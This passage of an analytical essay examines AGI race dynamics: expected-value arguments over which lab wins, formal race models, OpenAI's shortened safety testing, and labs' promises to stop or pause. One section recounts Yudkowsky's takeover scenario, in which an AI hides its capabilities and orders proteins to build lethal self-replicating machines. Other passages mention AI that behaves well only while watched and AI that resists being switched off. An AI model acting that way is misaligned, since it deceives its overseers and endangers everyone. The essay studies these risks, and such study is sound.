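The worth of the rival's future is also easy to misjudge, because each lab makes its own estimate. If the leaders of OpenAI and Google each rate the other's future at 0.3, both can justify racing until the chance of survival falls to 0.27. Someone who thought the two futures equally good would not accept any lower chance of survival to change the winner. OpenAI's founders disagreed even about their own side, since Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk four months earlier that his terms would let him become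 a dictator.

### When the winner matters

The winner matters much less when survival is unlikely. With Google again rated at 0.8 and a survival chance of 0.01 whoever wins, the future is worth 0.01 if OpenAI wins and 0.008 if Google wins, a difference of only 0.002. With a survival chance of 0.90, the difference would be 0.18.

When the chance of survival is 0.01, even a small improvement in safety is worth more than a better winner. Raising that chance to 0.02, with Google still winning, would add 0.008, four times as much as having OpenAI win instead of Google.

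If the chance of survival is 0.90, however, replacing Google with an equally dangerous OpenAI adds more value than making Google perfectly safe. Replacing Google would raise the value from 0.72 to 0.90, while making it perfectly safe would raise it to 0.80. If OpenAI's future counts as 1, this is true whenever the chance of survival is higher than the worth of Google's future. People who think extinction unlikely can therefore reasonably care more about who wins, without valuing human survival any less than Yudkowsky does.

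All these calculations assume that the two labs are equally careful. If one is more careful, who wins affects the chance that everyone dies. Suppose the two futures would be equally good, but the chance of survival would be 95% if the more careful lab won and 90% if the other did. If the careful lab had to race to win, and racing lowered the chance of survival by more than those five percentage points, it would do better to stay out.

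Brockman's sentence is true, but it applies only if everyone dies. It gives no reason to think the winner is unimportant when people may survive, especially when their survival may depend on who wins.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's stronger claim

Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and that whoever wins the race would therefore die along with everyone else. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mean a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding, and they do not claim that a safe one will always be impossible. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on the book's companion website, Soares writes of the AI companies that "if they get there, everyone dies", and calls their contest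 a "reckless suicide race".

The claim applies even to well-meaning builders who take ordinary care. In the *Full Transcript* of his 2023 Bankless interview, Yudkowsky compares a superintelligence to a chess program. A person who thinks they see a better move than the program's is wrong, and in the same way, people could not outwit a superintelligence with the wrong aims. He expects the aims to be wrong whatever the engineers wanted, because engineers train an AI rather than write out its aims.

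Yudkowsky described how it might happen. A lab makes a big advance, perhaps because investors have given it ten times as much money for chips, and its AI becomes able to write the next AI. The improved AI hides what it can do. It emails instructions to a laboratory that makes proteins to order, and pays some gullible person to mix the proteins when they arrive. The mixture produces microscopic machines that multiply using air and sunlight, and a couple of days later everyone on Earth dies in the same second. He said this was the disaster to expect from an AI only as clever as he is, and that a cleverer one might think of a better way. One can doubt the chemistry and still accept the general point that the outcome would be the same at OpenAI, Google or any other lab.

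In the formula, Yudkowsky would put the chance of survival near zero for every developer, as in the case where the better winner adds 0.002. He and Brockman could agree on the 2018 sentence and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Brockman saw reason to expand OpenAI because he thought it was about to solve safety, while Yudkowsky sees reason for every lab to stop because he thinks none is close to solving it.

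Soares thinks people who believe this should say so openly rather than talk about job losses or deepfakes (faked images and recordings), partly because listeners notice insincerity and partly because those problems have different remedies. Since mid-2023 he has discussed superintelligence with a number of elected officials, and he says they respond to honesty better than expected. One official told guests at a dinner party that self-improving AI might wipe everyone out and that somebody could build it within three years. Brockman also wanted to communicate the danger of extinction, but he was raising money to build AGI at the time.

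Yudkowsky's claim also leaves more room for differences between labs to matter than the book's title suggests. If he is right, it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, but it may matter who is close to building one, because a lab that agreed with him would refuse to take the last step, unlike one that thought he was a crank.

### Whether alignment is that hard

The most direct reply is that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares assume. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, read their book in 2025, before its publication. He was sceptical that AI's current course would lead to human extinction, though he allowed that this might be "a failure of imagination on my part". He still wanted prudent steps against the worst cases. Soares prints the comment among the book's endorsements. Shanahan's position shows that someone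 can take the danger seriously enough to act without believing that AI would kill everyone no matter who built it.

Emma Sky of Yale, another early reader, summarised the book as arguing that advanced AI could end civilisation "if misaligned even slightly". Much of that argument depends on the word "slightly". No employee shares an employer's aims exactly, and most companies survive this. An AI whose aims were a little off might be wasteful or dishonest and still place some value on keeping people alive. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that ordinary differences of aim have small effects because no employee can overpower everyone else, while a superintelligence could pursue its own aims to the extreme. That answer is strong if the AI cares nothing for people, but weaker if it cares about them imperfectly, because an AI with vast resources could keep humanity alive while giving up very little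 of its other aims.

The two sides also disagree about how much engineers can learn before AI becomes dangerous. In 2023 Yudkowsky said ChatGPT itself posed no danger because it was not clever enough to do anything really wrong. Engineers would have time to correct faults in weak systems if AI improved gradually from there, but not if it improved very quickly in a hard takeoff. Even if progress is gradual, a weak AI may behave well only because it could not get away with behaving badly.

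He hoped at the time for a ten-year lull in AI progress, though he did not predict one, and none came. AI has since become far more capable without killing everyone. This is only weak evidence against his prediction, which is about an AI that can outwit all of humanity, and nobody has built one yet.

Someone who cannot decide between these views can average them. Suppose there is an even chance that Yudkowsky is right and the probability of survival is 0.01, and an even chance that it is 0.90. With Google again rated at 0.8, a better winner then adds 0.091 on average, almost all of it from the case in which he is wrong. The nearly hopeless case still matters for planning, because extra time might help most there. If a slowdown raised survival in that case from 0.01 to 0.25, with Google still winning, the average gain would be 0.096, slightly more than the gain from a better winner. So even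 someone who gives Yudkowsky only an even chance of being right needs to consider how much a slowdown would help.

### Whether tyranny would be nearly as bad

OpenAI's founders could have replied that disasters other than extinction can also be irreversible. If one person used AGI to rule the world permanently, the future might be worth almost nothing. People who said "better dead than red" took a similar view of communism.

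Suppose a permanent dictatorship would be worth 0.05. If Google were certain to create one, staying out would be worth only 0.045, and OpenAI could justify almost any race. But nobody had grounds for such certainty. The discussion of the founders' motives used invented figures of a 20% chance of dictatorship if Google wins and 10% if a new lab does. If every other future is worth 1, Google's future is worth 0.81 on average and the new lab's 0.905. With survival at 0.90 without a race, racing is the better choice only if survival stays above about 0.81. Cutting the risk of dictatorship by ten percentage points therefore justifies about nine more points of extinction risk, even for someone who thinks the two disasters are almost equally bad.

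The calculation changes if a dictatorship would be worse than extinction, for instance because the ruler tortured people forever. The dictatorship would then have negative value, and a greater chance that everyone died first would count as an improvement. The founders wrote that they wanted to avoid a dictatorship, but they never said in the published emails that it would be worse than extinction.

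Some people who share Yudkowsky's fear think it hardly matters who aligns a superintelligence, as long as somebody does. They expect there would be plenty for everyone, so even an unpleasant winner would leave most people very happy. Others answer that alignment only makes an AI do what its makers want, and a dictator or a ruthless company could want something that would be hell for everybody else. This objection is surely right about the worst winners, but it may not justify a race. People who hold this view often trust no company or government with a superintelligence, so they would prefer a ban. OpenAI's founders had a reason to compete only because they trusted themselves more than Google.

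Yudkowsky can accept that tyranny would be terrible and still reply that a dictator needs an AI that obeys, which in his view nobody yet knows how to build.

### Whether a careful winner could save everyone

Brockman's email suggests another reply. If OpenAI was the only lab on course to solve safety, then its victory was the best way to keep everyone alive, and it mattered a great deal who won. This reply applies even if survival is very unlikely. Suppose humanity has a 0.01 chance of surviving if Google wins and a 0.05 chance if a more careful lab does. A win for the careful lab is then worth five times as much, even if survival would be equally good in either case.

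However, any lab can say this about itself, and Brockman offered no evidence for it in the email. His three years ran out in January 2021. Nobody had solved safety by then, even in broad strokes, and nobody has since. A lab's mistaken belief that it is about to solve the problem is worse than ordinary ignorance, because it gives the lab a reason to hurry.

Yudkowsky could add that care is of little use without knowledge, since a careful alchemist was no more likely than a careless one to turn lead into gold. But the careful alchemist might have noticed that the fumes were making him ill, and stopped. A careful lab could likewise notice that it did not understand its AI and refuse to go further, which is a real advantage over a lab that would carry on. It would keep that advantage only if it stayed just as careful with a rival close behind.

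## How a race lowers safety

A lab with a rival close behind has to decide how careful it can be without losing its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), published two years before OpenAI was founded, presents a mathematical model of that decision. Bostrom based his warnings about races on this model. It leaves out nearly everything about real companies, but it explains how people who all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

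### The 2013 model

Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, that represents its skill and resources. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team picks a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

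Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.3. A weaker team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.3, for a score of 0.4. This raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival's AI succeeds instead, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much less it values a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If OpenAI's leaders valued a future under OpenAI at 1 and a future under Google at 0.8, their enmity towards Google would be 0.2.

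The maximum capability μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 3, a strong team may be so far ahead that a weak one cannot catch it even by taking no precautions. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally able, which is Bostrom's worst case.

### How much safety each team chooses

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The result depends on what the teams know.

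Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. This was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when labs knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI would be. All n teams then reason alike and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s × (1 − e), so each extra victory gains it s × e. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain, ε × s × e/μ, equals the cost:

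s = μ / (n × e), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 0.5. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 0.8.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With two teams, a team of capability c wins if the other is weaker, which has probability c/μ. Try the rule that safety is a fixed fraction of capability, s = a × c. A team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − a) more capable than itself, because a more capable rival also spends more on safety. The gain is therefore a × c × e × ε/((1 − a) × μ), and the cost is ε × c/μ. They are equal when a × e = 1 − a, so that a = 1/(1 + e). With n teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, and the rule becomes:

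s = c / (1 + (n − 1) × e), again with a maximum of 1

Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 (μ = 1), and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster (e = 1). Each team then chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team wins, and its capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is about 0.67.

Finally, suppose everybody knows everybody's capability. Only the top two teams matter. If the leader has a lead of d and chooses a safety of s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then be worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking pays if the leader's s is greater than d/e, so the leader chooses:

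s = d / e, or 1 if that comes to more than 1

With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is 1/3, so at full enmity the chance of disaster is again about 0.67. These three rules match the paper's, and the table shows the chance of disaster under them for several kinds of race.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Nobody knows capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
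| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

### Applying the model to DeepMind and OpenAI

In Bostrom's model of an AI race, more teams usually raise the risk, because a team is harmed by making its own AI riskier only if it wins. A developer with no rivals takes every precaution in the model.

By this measure, if OpenAI turned a field of one into a field of two, it added more risk than the next three labs together. If μ and e are both 1 and nobody knows any team's capabilities, the second team raises the risk from zero to at least 50%, and the next three raise it from 50% to 80%. But DeepMind might have had other rivals anyway, and zero understates the risk from DeepMind alone. The model assumes that a team willing to go slowly enough can make its AI completely safe, which Yudkowsky denies.

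More teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the formula gives a 3% chance of disaster for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. Musk thought a DeepMind victory would be very bad news for the world, and in the model such a belief is dangerous whether or not it is correct. In a two-team race with μ = 1, lowering both labs' enmity from 0.7 to 0.2 would reduce the risk from 61% to 44% if each knew only its own capability, and from 54% to 19% if each also knew the other's. Armstrong and his colleagues suggested that rivals could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects,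 as Hassabis had hoped to do.

More surprisingly, information also raises the risk. A team that knows nothing about where it or its rivals stand has to weigh the chance that cutting corners would win it the race against the chance that it would have won anyway, only more safely. If it knows that it is almost level with its rival, it can see that a small cut in safety may decide the race. DeepMind and OpenAI know a good deal about each other's progress, since both release models every few months and outside testers rank them within days. They are also close together, so the rule for public information implies that they will take little care.

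However, a race is sometimes safer when labs know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. At an enmity of 0.2, a leader with a lead of 0.2 takes every precaution, but only if it knows it has that lead. Secrecy is safer when enmity is high and skill matters a lot, as in the last row of the table.

### Luck and the loser's accidents

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes both assumptions for a race between two states. In this version, a higher score only makes victory more likely, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. When luck matters a lot, neglecting safety does little to improve a side's chance of winning, so both sides are more careful.

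Enough luck also changes the result about information, so that making capabilities public lowers the risk. Rivals who learn that they are far apart relax, and rivals who learn that they are level have less reason to panic. In the plotted example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is worse than private information only above a decisiveness of about 6. At that level, a side whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. Nobody knows whether AGI research is more or less predictable than this, but it probably became more predictable once labs learned how reliably larger models improve.

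Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the American air force believed it was far behind. By the time the Americans learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, they had built forty of their own.

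A long lead doesn't always make a race safer either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Emery-Xu and his colleagues, models states deciding whether to use a risky new technology. In the model, a state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using the technology if the rivals are only moderately hostile, but when enmity is high, a larger gap increases the danger.

If the loser can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, because each side's safety depends partly on the other's precautions. Suppose that both contribute equally to safety, luck plays no part, and neither side knows its own or the other's capabilities. At full enmity and μ = 1, the formula in Emery-Xu and colleagues halves each side's safety from 0.5 to 0.25. The present situation is closer to this case than to one where only the winner can cause a disaster. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train and release powerful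 models, and an accident at the third-best lab could still kill people.

### When more money makes AI safer

The 2013 model also assumes that any increase in safety reduces speed. A lab with more resources might be able to increase both. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between safety and speed. As in the 2013 model, more companies mean more danger, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed. In the 2026 model, giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer when few companies compete, but more dangerous beyond a certain number of competitors.

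The number of competitors affects how to judge OpenAI's search for capital between 2017 and 2019. If only two or three labs were seriously trying to build AGI, the billions that OpenAI wanted could have paid for more safety work as well as more chips. With more competitors, the same money might have reduced safety. The more charitable reading, that the money would have improved safety, depends on safety spending that Brockman's January 2018 plan did not specify.

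In the same model, if there are many companies, they keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Wioletta Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect the companies whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." She and her colleagues think this helps explain why the heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while spending billions on building it.

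### A disaster that strikes everyone

The risk of a disaster fatal to every team may not make every team careful, as Dziuda's remark shows. A lab that stays out of the race is no safer from its rival's mistakes, so it has less reason to stay out.

The 2013 model can be used to calculate this effect. Suppose a failed AI ruined only the team that built it, and the losing team got 1 − e whatever happened to the winner. With no information, each team would choose a safety level of s = μ/n + 1 − e. For two teams with μ = 1 and an enmity of e = 0.7, that is 0.8, compared with 0.71 when disaster strikes everyone. At full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is the same in both cases, because the losing team gets nothing whether the winner's AI succeeds or fails.

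*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more extreme result, in which companies race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A company facing a costly and uncertain investment ordinarily gains by waiting. If the catastrophe would hurt it equally whoever caused it, waiting no longer protects it. But the size of the catastrophe can drop out of the company's decision completely only if a catastrophe is about equally likely whichever company wins. A lab that believes its own entry would make everyone hurry still has a reason to hold back.

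*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models three labs deciding how much of their computing power to use to make AI more capable. Each lab has two reasons to race: it wants the prize for being first, and others bear part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that automates programming to one that surpasses the best human experts in everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set the same level of computing power for all three to maximise their combined payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

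The prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders of removing the two causes. If the racing labs' risk is 25% instead of 75%, the prize accounts for 44%. Devoting more computing to safety without slowing down reduces the risk much less. If every lab raised safety's share of its computing from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

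Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the labs' eagerness to win until the model reproduced that speed, so neither figure is a finding. The comparison between the two causes is more informative than the dates.

In the same model, openness unexpectedly slows the race. If every lab published each discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Alexander had feared the opposite, that publication would let the careless Dr. Amoral set the pace. They disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about who can use the research. Gan assumes three labs with the same safety spending and no outside competitors, whereas Dr. Amoral is an outsider who does not care about safety. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late, hold things back and have foreign rivals who read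 what they publish.

### Rivals who can watch each other

Real labs change how careful they are over time. A lab may become more careful as it comes to believe the danger is close, or less careful after it sees a rival cut corners. Some labs' safety rules now allow for the second response. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that each keep advancing their technology until they decide to stop for good. A company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits, and stopping removes that risk.

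Suppose another month of progress would raise a company's profits by 2% if its rival stood still, but would carry a 3% risk of disaster. If the rival had already stopped, the company would stop too. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point where the gain no longer exceeds the risk, because whichever stops there first knows the other will follow. Competition may still push them further than a monopolist would go.

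The result is much worse if each company is slow to learn that the other has stopped. A company that stops may then fall behind before its rival notices, and both may race on until disaster is certain. But learning this quickly can also tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. If each company thinks the other is very likely the kind that would never stop, both race to disaster however rational they are.

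Information about a rival can reduce the danger if it shows that the rival has stopped, because a lab then has a reason to stop too. News that the rival is nearly level gives the lab a reason to hurry. Labs mostly reveal how good their released products are, which is closer to the second kind of news, and they keep their most capable systems to themselves for a time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of companies facing a common disaster, shows that any agreed pace is harder to keep when rivals have to wait longer to see a company's internal systems.

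### Shorter testing at OpenAI

All these models assume that competition tempts labs to take less care. The most direct evidence that this happens in practice is about how long OpenAI allows for testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight sources, reported that staff and outside groups had recently been getting just days to assess OpenAI's models for dangers (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). GPT-4, released in March 2023, was tested for six months. Testers of o3, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, had only days (The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One of them called this "reckless" and said it was the time to be more cautious, not less (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

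The sources attributed the hurry to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, and said the tests had become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could misuse a model by giving it extra training on, for example, biological weapons. Such a check requires special data and outside experts, and according to the report OpenAI had done this only with older and less capable models. Testers sometimes examined an unfinished version rather than the one the public would get, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

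OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient and that the unfinished versions were nearly identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI has separately said that it gives outside testers early versions of its models, including some with fewer safeguards so that testers can see what the model can really do. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning.

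The reply about efficiency is partly reasonable. A shorter period doesn't prove that less testing took place, since a computer can run in an afternoon what once took a team weeks. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't run the extra-training tests on its newer models. People also need time to find some dangers, because a tester has to think of a misuse before trying it. The two periods fit the 2013 model fairly well, since OpenAI had a long lead in chatbots in early 2023 and several companies were close by 2025. However, this comparison covers only two AI models, and the evidence about o3 comes mostly from unnamed people.

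### What staff told the court

Witnesses at the Musk trial in 2026 described similar pressure inside OpenAI. Rosie Campbell joined in 2021 and worked on preparing the company for AGI. She left in 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded both her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. She testified that people often talked about AGI and safety when she arrived, but that over time OpenAI became "more like a product-focused organization". According to NeuronFeed, she also said that Microsoft offered GPT-4 to Bing users in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had assessed it.

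Bing competes directly with Google, so the incident looks like a small example of what OpenAI's founders should have feared from a race, though it may also have been poor coordination between two companies. Campbell's broader complaint resembles that of Jan Leike, OpenAI's former head of alignment, who said when he left in 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central. A company without rivals can also neglect safety because products earn money, but rivals make each month of delay more expensive.

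Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, described a clearer case, in which fear of a rival led directly to a demand for speed. In February 2018 Musk told a meeting of 50 to 60 employees that Tesla would start competing with OpenAI for engineers. According to Achiam, Musk wanted to pursue AGI aggressively because he feared another company would reach it first and misuse it, and Achiam challenged the rushed timetable in front of everyone (The American Bazaar (2026)). His account calls for some caution because he still works for the company Musk was suing, but it agrees with the emails Musk wrote in the same weeks.

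### Experiments with people and AI models

A real lab's decisions have many causes, so researchers have also studied the race as a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Against a safe rival, for instance, a player earned 2.4 points by playing unsafe and 1 by playing safe.

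The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had made unsafe moves might lose everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe moves, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would behave differently under a maximum risk of 90% than under 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of an unsafe move was whether the rival had just made one. When a player had played safe and was level with the rival, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of the player playing unsafe next by about 1.8.

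The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. In one version of the analysis, after both players had chosen safely, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, which was barely statistically significant. In another version, the effect was not significant. After a player's own unsafe move, a lead had a different effect and may have raised the odds. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them.

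Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how carefully people would have played alone. The setback hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the danger that worries Yudkowsky would kill everyone. The finding that people copy a rival's carelessness is still useful because it matches the step-by-step decline Bostrom described.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI models with the human players in the same game and found that results varied widely between models. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. In races of three to five players, carelessness did not rise steadily with the number of competitors, although the simplest reading of the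 2013 model suggests it would.

GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33% of its moves) than when it was leading (20%), but when the researchers told it to play an executive with a large appetite for risk, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked a small Chinese model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The percentages are therefore very weak evidence of AI models' attitude to safety, and no evidence of how the companies that make them behave.

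### When competition makes AI safer

Competition can also reward care, as Brundage argued. Car makers fit airbags partly because buyers want them, and a company choosing a chatbot for its customers will avoid one that insults them or leaks their data. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who were worried about safety developed an algorithm that trained an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a text generator into ChatGPT, which was better behaved and far more popular than its predecessors. Competition for customers spread the method through the industry.

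One lab's caution may make another more cautious. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to switch to safe development after their rival had played safe. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. Gan finds a smaller effect, with rivals slowing only partly.

Customers also reward a developer only for avoiding faults that they can notice and care about. A bank can test whether a chatbot gives its clients wrong answers, but it cannot easily test whether a much more capable successor would resist being switched off. If that successor harmed the whole world, the bank would bear only a tiny part of the damage.

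## Promises to stop racing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. About ten weeks earlier, Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race.

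### How the stop-and-assist clause would work

Altman had sent Musk the clause on 2 April, in almost exactly the words OpenAI later published. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* contain no discussion of how the promise would work. But OpenAI changed its definition of AGI, on which the clause depends. The draft defined AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable "creative" work, and the published charter dropped the word "creative". An AI that beat people at writing, design and research might have met the first definition. To meet the second, it may also have to do a lot of manual work, so OpenAI can say for longer that nobody has built AGI.

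The charter does not name anyone to judge whether a rival shares OpenAI's values, cares enough about safety or is close to AGI, so the decision falls to OpenAI, which would have to stop competing. In 2018 DeepMind was the rival most likely to be close to AGI. Less than seven months before the charter, Brockman and Sutskever had written that they shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under Hassabis, so they were unlikely to call Hassabis's lab value-aligned. The promise therefore did little about the race OpenAI was in, though it could have applied to a later, more trusted competitor.

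OpenAI planned to settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". "Success" could mean building AGI first or building it at all. Suppose three equally good labs are competing and one of them is certain to build AGI within two years. If success means being first, each has a one-in-three chance, so none meets the trigger even though the race is close. If it means building AGI at all, all three may meet the trigger at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which rival to help. The trigger works best when one careful lab is well ahead, which is also when a race does the least harm.

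The promise is even harder to apply if two labs make it. If each sincerely thinks it is the more careful, each will wait for the other to stop, and both will continue without breaking their promise. An outside judge could decide which lab should stop, but the charter does not provide for one.

A leading lab might also refuse OpenAI's help, because the helpers would learn its secrets and could start competing again after a quarrel. Even then, most of the benefit would remain, because OpenAI stopping would give the leader more time to test its AI. But the leader would gain that time only if no third lab was close behind, and there are more strong labs now than in 2018.

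OpenAI's capped-profit structure put the charter ahead of investors' returns, which at least gave the company the legal means to keep its promise. In the announcement Altman drafted in March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors received nothing. Altman told Musk in 2022 that the structure also let the board "cancel all equity if needed for safety". The directors would still have needed the nerve to do so when employees' own shares were at stake.

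### Whether the promise still stands

The charter, including its stop-and-assist promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, had listed the promise among the protections at risk. After the final deal, the campaign wrote that the promise survived "along with rest of the OpenAI Charter".

But OpenAI no longer includes the promise when it describes how it works. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company, none of which commits it to stop for anyone. The nearest passage is a prediction that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". Euronews (2026) treated the document as a new version of the charter, though Altman did not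 mention the charter in it.

The new passage is weaker in most respects. It has no trigger, and OpenAI expects to resume its own work afterwards, whereas the charter would have had it assist another project. It is better in one respect, since it could cover several labs stopping together, whichever of them was ahead. Altman also writes that power over superintelligence should not sit with "a small handful of companies", and the stop-and-assist clause would have concentrated that power further by giving the leading project its closest rival's help. That may be why the clause is missing, but Altman gives no reason, although he promises in the same document to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change".

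Another promise that depended on AGI appears to have ended the next day, 27 April, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who traced its wording over time. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once somebody achieved AGI.

OpenAI has never stopped competing with a rival in order to help it. Anthropic is the obvious test of the charter's promise, since it has published more about its safety rules than most companies and by late 2026 was level with OpenAI or slightly ahead. Under the charter, OpenAI could reasonably answer that Anthropic does not share its values, that AGI is still more than two years away, or that Anthropic is not far enough ahead. It has given none of these answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise, has broken it or has forgotten it.

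### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to protect them, a promise that did not require it to judge its rivals. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted AI models into safety levels, an idea copied from the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic's models at the time were at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to have strong protection against theft in place before training such a model, and further safeguards before releasing one.

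Anthropic promised to test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold, and at least every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning early enough that computing power could grow another sixfold before the model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff worked out whether the danger was real. If a model had already passed into the next level, Anthropic would lock away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and its executives would decide whether to delete them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. This was sensible, because a company that needs the income from its next model to pay for its computers cannot wait long.

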